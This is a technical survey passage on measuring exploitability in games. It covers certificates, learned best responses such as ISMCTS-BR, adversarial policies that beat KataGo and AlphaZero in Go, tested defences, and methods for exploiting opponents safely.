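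Some games have no small certificate. In repeated matching pennies, one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails in every round. If only the second player sees the earlier choices, a certificate for a close approximation to equilibrium needs almost the whole tree. In games without hidden information or chance, a certificate can be as small as roughly the square root of the tree's size. Even that would be far too large for no-limit hold'em, because the square root of 10¹⁶⁰ is 10⁸⁰.

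The method is also better suited to finding new policies than to measuring existing ones. Zhang and Sandholm left open how to find the smallest part of the tree that certifies a policy chosen in advance. Someone with a finished program would need a way to do this.

Zhang and Sandholm extended certificates to games with unknown chance probabilities that can be played through a simulator. Their method estimates the probabilities from the games played so far and widens the payoff limits to allow for sampling error. After t games, the limits are correct with probability at least 1 − 2/t². The upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many games. They proved that no method can do substantially better in general, because it takes about 1/ε² trials to tell whether a random payoff averages ε more or ε less than a known alternative.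 In experiments, the method gave useful bounds after fewer games than the tree had nodes.

### Estimates from logged games

In some applications, experimenting with new policies is expensive or risky, and only records of past games are available. Abe and Kaneko's *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* estimates exploitability from such records. In a Markov game, both players see the current state and choose actions at the same time, which produces a payoff and a new state. The method doesn't require the rules that determine the payoff or the new state.

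The first step is to estimate how any two policies would do against each other. The simplest way is to reweight the logged games. If a new policy chooses an action twice as often as the logged player did, games with that action count double. These ratios multiply over a whole game, so a few games can dominate the estimate. Abe and Kaneko reduce this problem by learning a model of how good each action is and using the reweighted games only to correct the model's errors. They then search for the responder with the highest estimated winnings for each side and add the two results to estimate NashConv.

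The logs must contain every action that the policies under evaluation might take, often enough to keep the ratios bounded, which is difficult in long games. If the logged player chose uniformly among three actions for ten rounds, only one game in 59,049 would follow a given deterministic responder throughout. The search also covers only a chosen class of responders, and if the true best response lies outside it, the quantity being estimated is too low. Random error can instead make the estimate too high, because the search favours responders that had lucky results in the logs. The estimate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n logged games, provided the ratios are bounded, the class of responders isn't too complex and the learned models improve quickly enough with more data.

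Abe and Kaneko tested this on very small games. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, 250 logged games gave a typical error of 0.0036. In a two-round version with payoffs of up to 50 points in the second round, the error was 4.33 after 1,000 games, compared with 15.5 for simple reweighting. They also used the estimates to choose policies for a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. They could not calculate exploitability accurately even in this small game, so they compared the chosen policies by their win rates. They left large games with hidden information to future work.

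## Can a best response be learned, and what have learned ones found?

Local best response (LBR) looks one action ahead and then relies on a rule of thumb that suits only poker. An exploiter can instead learn the value of each situation against a particular program by playing thousands of games against it. Because the opponent's policy is fixed, this is a one-player problem, the kind reinforcement learning was designed for. In practice, learners fall short of an exact best response, so their winnings, like LBR's, are only a lower bound on exploitability.

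### How ISMCTS-BR works

Timbers and colleagues built their exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, on Monte Carlo tree search, the method that DeepMind's AlphaZero uses to choose moves in chess and Go. The search simulates many continuations of the game and gradually concentrates on the actions that have led to the best results. A neural network suggests promising actions and estimates how good each situation is. When it is the exploiter's turn, it proceeds as follows:

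1. Like LBR, it uses the opponent's policy to work out the exact probability of every hidden state (in poker, every hand the opponent could have). It then draws one of these states at random.
2. It simulates play from that state. On its own turns, it picks the action with the best average result so far, plus a bonus for actions that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, it draws an action from the opponent's policy.
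3. When the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, it adds the situation and uses the network's estimate of its value. If the game ends first, it uses the actual payoff.
4. It updates the averages along the path, draws a new hidden state and repeats.
5. After a set number of simulations, it chooses its action according to how often the search tried each one.

The games provide training data for the network. Let z be the final result of a game and v the network's earlier prediction of it. Let π(a) be the share of simulations that went to action a, and p(a) the probability that the network had suggested. Training reduces

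(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term makes the value estimates more accurate, the second moves the network's suggestions toward the actions the search favored, and the third keeps the weights θ small. A better network improves the search, which produces better data for the next round of training.

This search differs from earlier versions for games with hidden information mainly by using exact probabilities in the first step. In Kuhn poker, the cautious beginner bets only with the king. If the exploiter holds the queen and faces a bet, every draw gives the opponent the king, and the search learns to fold. A search that drew the jack and the king equally often would value calling at 0 and folding at −1, so it would call and lose 2 chips every time, however many simulations it ran.

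The method requires listing every hidden state. This is practical for two-card poker hands but not for Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges forty pieces and the number of possible arrangements is far too large. If the opponent's program is too slow to use in simulations, the exploiter can instead use a second network trained to imitate it. This may weaken the exploiter, but the bound stays valid as long as the final games are against the real program.

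### Checks against known answers

Timbers and colleagues first tested the exploiter in cases where they knew or could closely estimate how much a best response would win. Against uniformly random play, it earned at least 95% of that amount in every game except limit hold'em, where it earned 90%. The games included Leduc hold'em, three sizes of Goofspiel, Connect Four and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive.

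They also tested it against four crude poker policies. The table gives its winnings as a percentage of a best response's.

| Game | Always fold | Always raise | Call or raise by coin flip | Always call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Limit hold'em | 100 | 89 | 94 | 97 |
| No-limit hold'em, with only pot-sized and all-in bets | 100 | 77 | 95 | 99 |

The 77% is probably too low. Nobody had calculated the exact exploitability of always raising in no-limit, so the researchers divided by 50 big blinds per game, which they argue is an upper limit.

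These opponents ignore their cards, so the researchers also tried policies produced by only ten iterations of CFR+, which respond to the situation but still have fairly large flaws. In small versions of Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, the exploiter found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true NashConv.

In limit hold'em, LBR did slightly better than ISMCTS-BR against the player that always calls, because LBR's assumption that nobody will bet again is exactly true of that opponent. Its rule of thumb hurt LBR against the random player, from which it won 2,845 mbb/g. ISMCTS-BR won 3,980 mbb/g, close to the exact exploitability of 4,400. Against the coin-flipping player in no-limit, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per game, about twice the best LBR result of 24.4.

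ISMCTS-BR's result against Slumbot, a serious no-limit program, was less clear-cut. It won 1,259 mbb/g, which is more than LBR won with 56 bet sizes in every round but less than a third of what LBR won when its designers made it wait until the last two rounds to bet. The comparison is imperfect because ISMCTS-BR played a reconstruction of the 2016 program, made from the original data files with newer code. Still, a general learner apparently missed most of a weakness that a simple rule exposed after being adjusted by someone with poker knowledge.

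### Two versions of AlphaZero

ISMCTS-BR also works in Go, where there are no hidden states to sample. Timbers and colleagues trained two Go programs with AlphaZero's method. One learned to evaluate positions from the final results of games, as the original AlphaZero did, and the other learned from its own evaluations 25 moves later. The first program won only 23% of the games between them, but ISMCTS-BR won about 20% of its games against the first and 40% against the second. The researchers concluded that the first program was less exploitable, even though it was the weaker player.

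Those figures are too low to support this conclusion. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an exploiter that wins 20% of its games averages −0.6, and one that wins 40% averages −0.2. These negative lower bounds give no information about exploitability, because either program would average 0 against a copy of itself.

The researchers then trained the exploiter in stages, first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This gave the exploiter some early wins to learn from, and its success rate rose to around 90%. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) interpreted the same results less favourably, as a success rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. Even a 65% success rate gives an average payoff of 0.3, which is a meaningful lower bound on exploitability.

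Training the exploiter better raised the figures, with no change in how AlphaZero was made. The earlier 20% and 40% must therefore have largely reflected the exploiter's limits. A ranking based on such numbers can put a program first merely because its flaws are harder for one particular learner to find.

In an earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues describe training exploiters against successive versions of an AlphaZero-style chess program. The exploiter beat the version from 50,000 training steps but failed against those from 100,000 steps or more. Those later versions could still be beaten. With search, the program could beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, only up to level 5, and without search it lost even to level 0. The researchers attribute the exploiter's failure to its starting with random play and never winning a game, which left it nothing to learn from.

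The earlier version also shows how the exploiter beat AlphaZero at Go. The exploiter waited to pass until the board was almost full. AlphaZero then passed too, which ended the game, and the computer's scoring gave the exploiter the win. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones, and AlphaZero would have won. AlphaZero's network had predicted a certain win, probably because such positions had come up only early in training and it had since lost the ability to predict their outcomes.

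How serious this flaw is depends on which rules matter to the user. AlphaZero lost under the rules of the experiment, so the lower bound is correct. But the bound applies to Go with computer scoring, and may be of little use for judging how exploitable AlphaZero is in Go as people play it.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, and so simulate its replies, but could not see its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has this much access.

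Their exploiter started from random play and trained only on its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it took KataGo's replies directly from KataGo's network, as if KataGo didn't search. Simulating KataGo's search would have multiplied the computation by the number of simulations KataGo used. The exploiter first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search. It advanced to the next opponent each time its win rate passed a threshold.

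The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of what KataGo's training took. It won in much the same way as the AlphaZero exploiter, by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the exploiter was ahead under computer scoring.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing before it was safe to do so, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games. But the patch also often kept KataGo from passing in seki, standoffs where whoever plays next loses stones and the right move is to pass. Another exploiter learned to set up such positions. This exploiter beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

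Training a new exploiter against the patched KataGo produced a much more serious attack. The exploiter gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the exploiter's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also works on the unpatched program.

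| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet its average loss to the exploiter is about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. More search helps, but KataGo still loses most of its games at ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware. That result comes from only 50 games, so the exploiter's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

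This exploiter took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which the researchers estimate is about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 simulations. Amateurs beat both exploiters, which is strong evidence that the exploiters win because of specific errors by KataGo rather than skill at Go.

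### People can repeat the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the exploiter's games and then used the ring attack himself, without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program unconnected to the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone.

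He also beat KataGo and the program Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. A person who understood the attack could adapt it to other programs, and other players have since repeated it against several, including FineArt and ELF OpenGo. Without further training, the exploiter itself transferred poorly, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search predicted these programs' replies wrongly.

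These results weaken the argument that a best response matters only if an opponent knows the whole policy. The researchers needed a copy of KataGo and a lot of computing to find the attack, but it could then be used without either, and it worked on programs they had never been able to inspect.

### Three attempts at a defence

Amateurs can learn to beat the ring attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before their own stones are in danger. KataGo also learned to beat the original attack, but it remained vulnerable to a variation. In December 2022, its developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the exploiter used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its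 games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after longer training, along with two others. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an exploiter against KataGo and training KataGo against that exploiter. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program might therefore evaluate a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings.

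They trained new exploiters against each defended program, with the same access as before. The second column gives the compute used to train the exploiter, including any earlier exploiter it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the program. The other columns give the exploiter's win rate at three levels of search by the defended program.

| Defence and exploiter | Training cost | 512 simulations | 4,096 simulations | 65,536 simulations |
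|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023: new "gift" attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023: ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024: ring attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds: final exploiter in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds: first separate exploiter | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds: second separate exploiter | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer: ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

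None of the defences stopped newly trained exploiters, and almost all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the exploiter capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. This brings one of the exploiter's dead groups back to life.

The transformer's compute figure looks out of line because the researchers trained that program for only 563 GPU-days. With enough search, it could still play at a top professional level, and it won two of three games against professionals. Its failure is good evidence that the convolutional network isn't the cause of the weakness. The original exploiter beat it in 2.5% of games with no extra training. The researchers also constructed a ring position, on a small 11-by-11 board, that Black should win. With 512 simulations, the program estimated White's chance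 of winning at 79.9%. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced that to 1.7%, which was about right for the new position. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because a program that plays only itself may never reach positions that reveal the error.

Training against a known attack was an effective defence and took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous round's exploiter, at 256 simulations. More search also helped against some new attacks. The two separate exploiters won over 80% of games against the nine-round program at 512 simulations, but hardly any at 4,096.

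Pelrine tried several of the new attacks by hand. One ring attack worked on his third attempt against the December 2023 KataGo, which was using 4,096 simulations. Another took him more than 20 attempts, with 512 simulations. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used a single simulation. The transformer program was the easiest to beat, even with 65,536 simulations.

### When an exploiter stops improving

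The two separate exploiters stopped improving when they were winning only about one game in twenty at 4,096 simulations. With only these two as evidence, the nine-round program might have looked safe at high levels of search. But the final exploiter in the series won 59% of its games at 4,096 simulations and 42% at 65,536. The 42% is too low to give a positive lower bound on exploitability, but it is still a warning, because the exploiter wins by provoking blunders and had never trained against more than 512 simulations.

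The same problem appeared within the series. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the exploiters did badly against the KataGo versions they had trained against, even at 16 simulations. The final exploiter beat all three versions, so the earlier exploiters had probably settled on poor attacks. Ranking by their results would have made those three versions look like the most robust of the nine.

Tseng and colleagues found no reliable way to predict whether more training would help. The original ring exploiter made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding an attack that worked against heavy search. The starting point also mattered. An exploiter that began as a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps, although it already played Go far better than any successful exploiter.

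A later defence still needs to be tested against a retrained exploiter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million human games, then played both against the original ring exploiter. They played 720 games in all, each starting from one of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The exploiter won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against the combined one. The improvement is large, but they did not retrain the exploiter against the new network. KataGo's first defence reduced the same exploiter's wins to almost nothing, then failed against a retrained one.

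### Learned responses for continuous actions

In Go and poker, an exploiter chooses from a list of actions. In other games, players choose amounts, positions or times from a continuous range, so an exact calculation can't try every action. Martin and Sandholm developed two methods for such games, together called ApproxED. Both train the policies and their exploiters at the same time, so that the policies become less exploitable.

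A simple game shows why this is difficult. The first player picks a number x between −1 and 1, the second picks y from the same range, and the second pays the first xy. At equilibrium both choose 0. The second player's best response is −1 if x is positive and 1 if x is negative, so the first player loses |x| in the worst case.

Suppose each player repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that improves their own payoff. The first player moves x up when y is positive and down when y is negative. The second player moves y down when x is positive and up when x is negative. The pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) without reaching it. With steps of size η, its distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) with each step, until it reaches the edge of the range. Whenever x changes sign, the second player's old reply becomes a bad reply, and learning a new one takes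 time.

The first ApproxED method learns a function that maps each policy to a reply, instead of learning a single reply. In this game the function might be b(x) = −wx, with w positive. The first player's payoff is then −wx², which improves as x moves toward 0 from either side. The reply has the right sign whether x is positive or negative, so the circling stops. In larger games, the function is a neural network. If the policies are also neural networks, it takes their weights as input.

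The second method keeps several candidate replies for each player and trains the policy against whichever is currently best. In the example, candidates at −1 and 1 would be enough. If only the best candidate were trained, the same one might stay best throughout and leave the others useless, as happened in some of the games Martin and Sandholm tried, so they train all the candidates but give more weight to the better ones. With three candidates, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

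Both methods did better than earlier ones in tests on a range of continuous games. They don't need the exact best responses that exploitability descent requires, but they reduce only an estimate of NashConv. That estimate is a lower bound, so training can reduce it either by improving the policies or by shifting them toward ones that the learned responses exploit poorly. Training a separate exploiter after the policies are final would help show which has happened.

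### What learned exploiters cost

A learned exploiter is a poor substitute for an exact best response when one can be computed. For a policy stored as a table in Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues could compute an exact best response in 30 microseconds. Their learned exploiter took 150 seconds, five million times as long, and found only an approximate one. For each large experiment in the published version, they used about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the games and another four to train the network.

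Most of the computing goes into playing the opponent. The ring exploiter learned from about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo trained on. But its computing was a much larger share of KataGo's, because many of those games were against KataGo with thousands of simulations per move. Its training would have taken six years on a single V100 processor.

The compute needed to train exploiters also limits how much training against them can achieve. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 5,114 GPU-days training exploiters, about 18 times the 282 they spent training KataGo to resist them. They suggest that if attacks took less compute, defenders could train against many more of them.

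Some recent work uses simpler exploiters or avoids training them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which trains no opponent and searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly. The paper contrasts MADRID with the compute-intensive tree searches behind ISMCTS-BR and the KataGo attack. A situation MADRID finds adds to a lower bound on exploitability only if an opponent can bring it about in a real game.

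*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate exploiter for each seat with a standard learning method from OpenSpiel. With three players, the exploiters' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of Solly. Solly may have become harder to beat, or the exploiters may have had more trouble learning, and their winnings alone don't show which.

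## When does exploitability say too little, or mislead?

As in Connect Four, the exploitability of a deterministic chess program can take only a few values. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong program with one losing line can score the same as a program that always resigns.

Random choices make the scale finer. Suppose a program secretly picks one of ten openings before each game as White, and only one of them has a flaw that loses by force. If the program can hold a draw in the other nine, a best response wins a tenth of the games and draws the rest. Assuming perfect play in chess is a draw, White's loss is 0.1 instead of 1. In poker, the random deal has a similar effect, which is why the deterministic program PULPO had a middling exploitability of 399 mbb/g.

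### How hard is the flaw to find?

Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs. They compared two policies in Leduc hold'em, one that always folds and one from seven iterations of CFR+. The exact exploitability is 1 for always folding and 1.01 for the CFR+ policy, but their learned exploiter took longer to beat the CFR+ policy. Any bet beats a player who always folds, while the CFR+ policy's mistakes depend on the cards and the betting.

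The same measure gave a sensible ordering in Go. In the earlier version of their paper, the exploiter eventually beat AlphaZero however much AlphaZero searched, but took much longer when AlphaZero ran more simulations per move.

However, training time depends on the exploiter as well as the policy. The staged training described earlier raised the exploiter's success against AlphaZero to about 90% without any change to AlphaZero. The exploiter's starting point, its access to the program and the size of its search could also change the result. A flaw that takes a learner months to find might take an expert an afternoon, and once someone has published it, others don't have to search for it. The difficulty of finding a flaw is therefore useful for comparing policies under one fixed training procedure, but it has no natural unit and gives no guarantee.

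### Opponents who don't know the policy

Computing a best response requires knowing the complete policy, which real opponents seldom do. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, object that exploitability therefore doesn't measure how likely the worst case is. They propose testing a policy against a range of "pretty-good responses", opponents who adapt to the policy but have limited power to exploit it. The range runs from an opponent who doesn't adapt at all to a full best response.

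The biased rock-paper-scissors player from earlier, who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, shows what this adds. A best response wins 1/4 of a point per game. Suppose instead that the opponent watches one game and then plays whatever beats the move they saw. Half the time they see rock and switch to paper, which wins 1/4 on average. A quarter of the time they see paper and switch to scissors, which loses 1/4, and a quarter of the time they see scissors and switch to rock, which breaks even:

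1/2 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/16

An opponent who watches two games and plays the best response to what they saw wins 5/64 on average, and their average winnings approach 1/4 as they watch more games. Exploitability gives only the limit of 1/4, while a plot of winnings against games watched would show how quickly an opponent can learn to exploit the bias.

*Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation* (Davis, 2015) also trained policies against opponents of this kind. In Leduc hold'em, these policies did better than an equilibrium policy against opponents that used a tree search to learn from sampled play against the policy they faced.

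In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) give some idea of how much play an opponent has to observe to exploit a policy in limit hold'em. They recorded how often a program took each action in each situation of a simplified game, then computed a best response to those frequencies. They typically used five million hands, although one million gave reasonable results. Their response to the program PsOpti4 won 137 mbb/g from it, compared with a previous best of 75 mbb/g.

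A person playing 200 hands an hour would need 5,000 hours to play a million hands. The method also requires the program's private cards from every hand, which a real opponent doesn't see after a fold. And the researchers got the most useful data by having the program play against an opponent that called and raised at random, which would be expensive in a match for money.

These obstacles largely disappear for someone who has a copy of the program. They can choose its opponents, look at its cards and run millions of hands without losing anything. A leaked or published model gives every opponent this access, and every copy has the same flaws. The ring attack on KataGo even worked on programs the attackers had never had a copy of.

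### Programs that adapt or search

Exploitability is defined for a fixed policy. A program that searches during play can still have a fixed policy, as DeepStack does, provided its action probabilities depend only on the current situation. But changing the amount of search changes the policy, so researchers have to report the search budget with the score. Strictly speaking, KataGo's losses at different numbers of simulations are losses by different policies.

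A program that learns between games is harder to score. One simple learner uses fictitious play, choosing the best response to its counts of the opponent's past moves. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, point out that an opponent who knows this rule can predict each move. If the learner opens with rock, the opponent plays paper. The learner then plays scissors to beat paper, and the opponent plays rock. The counts are now one paper and one rock, to which the best response is paper, so the opponent plays scissors. The learner loses every game because it adapts predictably.

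Measuring a player's policy at one moment can give a misleading score. Suppose a player secretly picks a move at random before a match and repeats it throughout. At any point, the current policy has an exploitability of 1. In a match of one game, nobody can profit from this player, because each move is equally likely. In a match of 100 games, the opponent sees the move in the first game and wins the other 99, for an average gain of 0.99 per game.

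The definition works again if we treat the whole match as one long game, with the results so far as part of each information set. The learning rule is then a fixed policy for that longer game, and a best response can include plans that span several games, such as setting a trap early on. But the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Each game of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so ten games have about 3.5 billion possible histories. For long matches, researchers again rely on lower bounds from trained exploiters.

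### What safety costs against weak opponents

An equilibrium policy may win much less against a weak opponent than a best response would. In the earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium policy for Leduc hold'em against a badly trained neural network that was more exploitable than random play. The near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of what a best response could have won. In liar's dice, it won 87%, so the shortfall varies a lot from game to game.

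A best response to a model of the opponent wins as much as possible against that model, but it can lose badly if the model is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling built one against A60, a very weak limit hold'em program. It won 2,170 mbb/g from A60 and lost 701 mbb/g to A80, another weak program. Their compromise is the restricted Nash response, the solution to a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The player doesn't know which is happening. The solution ranges from an ordinary equilibrium policy when p is 0 to a best response to the model when p is 1.

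Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out the whole trade-off. Suppose the model is again the biased player. The winnings against that player are a quarter of the difference between the probabilities of playing paper and scissors. The table gives the best result for several limits on the worst-case loss.

| Probabilities of rock, paper and scissors | Winnings from the biased player | Worst-case loss |
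|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1/6, 5/6, 0 | 5/24 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Until the worst-case loss reaches 1/3, the player shifts probability from scissors to paper, and each extra point of risk adds half a point of winnings. After that, the probability of scissors is zero and paper can only replace rock, so each extra point of risk adds only an eighth of a point. The third policy gets two-thirds of the possible winnings with a third of the maximum risk.

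The restricted Nash response maximises p times the winnings minus (1 − p) times the worst-case loss. The result is the uniform policy for p below 2/3, the third policy in the table for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper for p above 8/9. The policies in between are optimal only at exactly p = 2/3 or p = 8/9, where they tie for best.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proved that no policy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss can win more from the model than the restricted response does. If the restricted response has a worst-case loss of ε, an opponent who plays freely holds it to ε below the game value. Another policy that is at least as safe does no worse when the opponent plays freely. If it also won more from the model, it would do better in the modified game overall, and the restricted response wouldn't be that game's solution.

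For seven hold'em programs, the researchers chose p so that the worst-case loss was close to 100 mbb/g. They then played each response against the program it was built for and against all eight programs in the experiment, including a near-equilibrium one, and measured the results in mbb/g.

| Target program | Near-equilibrium program's winnings from target | Restricted response's winnings from target | Best response's winnings from target | Restricted response's average against all eight | Best response's average against all eight |
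|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 43 | −129 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | 57 | −14 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 78 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 46 | −148 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 | 59 | 3 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 | 58 | −11 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 | 54 | 2 |

All seven restricted responses had positive averages, and each beat its target by more than the near-equilibrium program did. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so the restricted responses gave up little or nothing against the whole field. The "best responses" fit a model in a simplified game, which may be why one of them won slightly less from S1239 than the restricted response did.

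The 100 mbb/g limit also applies only in the simplified game, and losses in full hold'em can be much larger. The matches are good evidence that the restricted responses are less brittle than best responses, but they don't establish the worst-case loss.

Using a single value of p also treats every part of the model as equally reliable, although some situations come up thousands of times in the data and others never. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, let the probability of following the model vary with the amount of data for each situation. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adjusts this probability during play, as confidence in the model grows, and limits each response's exploitability.

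### Limiting the loss over a whole match

Even when the loss in each game is limited, losses can add up over many games. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every policy the program uses, including any it uses only to learn about the opponent, to guarantee at least a reference value minus a fixed allowance. With an allowance of 0.01 points per game, a program could fall a total of 10 points short of the reference over 1,000 games.

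McCracken and Bowling limit the total. Their program has an allowance for risk, which it updates after each game:

new allowance = old allowance + f(t + 1) + result − game value

Here t is the number of the game just played, and the result is averaged over the program's random choices. The program can take more risk in the next game after a good result, and must take less after a bad one. They set f(t) to β/t, where β is the most a policy can lose below the game value. The allowance starts at f(1) = β, so the program can use any policy in the first game. The total expected loss over T games can't exceed β(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T). In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1, so the limit is about 7.5 points over 1,000 games, compared with 1,000 points for a learner that the opponent can predict.

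They added this rule to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors tournament, one at a time. Scores rose significantly for 15, mostly the weaker ones, and none fell significantly. Uniform random play, which no opponent can beat on average, had come 20th of 25 in the original tournament.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm found algorithms that exploit an opponent without taking any expected risk, and characterised when this is possible. An earlier paper had conjectured that it was impossible. The algorithms depend on gifts, which are mistakes that lose money to an equilibrium policy. The program keeps track of the gifts it has received and risks only that much on exploiting the opponent.

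In Kuhn poker, one optimal policy for the first player always bets the king, bluffs with the jack a third of the time and never bets the queen. If the second player holds the jack and calls a bet, the first player must have the king and wins 2 chips instead of the 1 they would win from a fold. That deal comes up one time in six, so an opponent who always makes this call gives away an average of 1/6 of a chip per game. The first player can risk up to that amount on riskier play and still expect at least the game value overall.

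Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even against the uniform policy. Trying to win more than that involves some risk, though the risk can be very small over a long match. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines regret minimization with equilibrium play to exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games, and describes the expected risk as essentially zero.

### StratFormer and the missing best response

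*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a neural network to recognise an opponent's habits in Leduc hold'em and adapt to them. The network first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium policy. It then trains toward a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to each training opponent. For opponents exploitable for 0.4 big blinds or more, it trains toward the best response alone.

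The researchers tested it on 12 opponents it had not faced in training. On average, it won 0.106 more big blinds per hand than an equilibrium policy did with the same deals, and it came out ahead against eight of them. The largest gain was 0.821, against a wildly aggressive opponent with an exploitability of 1.26. It did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play against an opponent who called too often, apparently because it tried to bluff an opponent who rarely folded.

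Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as maintaining "near-equilibrium safety" because it did only 0.050 worse than the equilibrium policy against an equilibrium opponent. This is weak evidence of safety because an equilibrium opponent can miss large weaknesses, as the matches against Cepheus showed. A harder test would be an opponent who plays wildly until StratFormer has adapted, then changes tactics. The researchers didn't compute or train a best response to StratFormer, so its exploitability over a match is unknown.

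### More players, or payoffs that aren't zero-sum

With three players, even a policy from an exact equilibrium can do badly. Li and Huang (2026) give a small example in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*. The first player chooses to pass or attack, and at the same time the second chooses to stay or duck. The third player has no choices. The payoffs in each row add up to zero.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Third player's payoff |
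|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass | Duck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | Stay | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Attack | Duck | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Passing and staying form an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing alone, so NashConv is zero. But the first player can switch to attacking without losing anything, and the second player then loses 1 to the third player. If the first and third players had secretly agreed to share their winnings, the first player would profit from attacking.

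This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a switch that leaves the first player's payoff unchanged can't lower the second's. In this example, the second player could have guaranteed a payoff of 0 by ducking, but a NashConv of zero doesn't distinguish that safe policy from the unsafe one.

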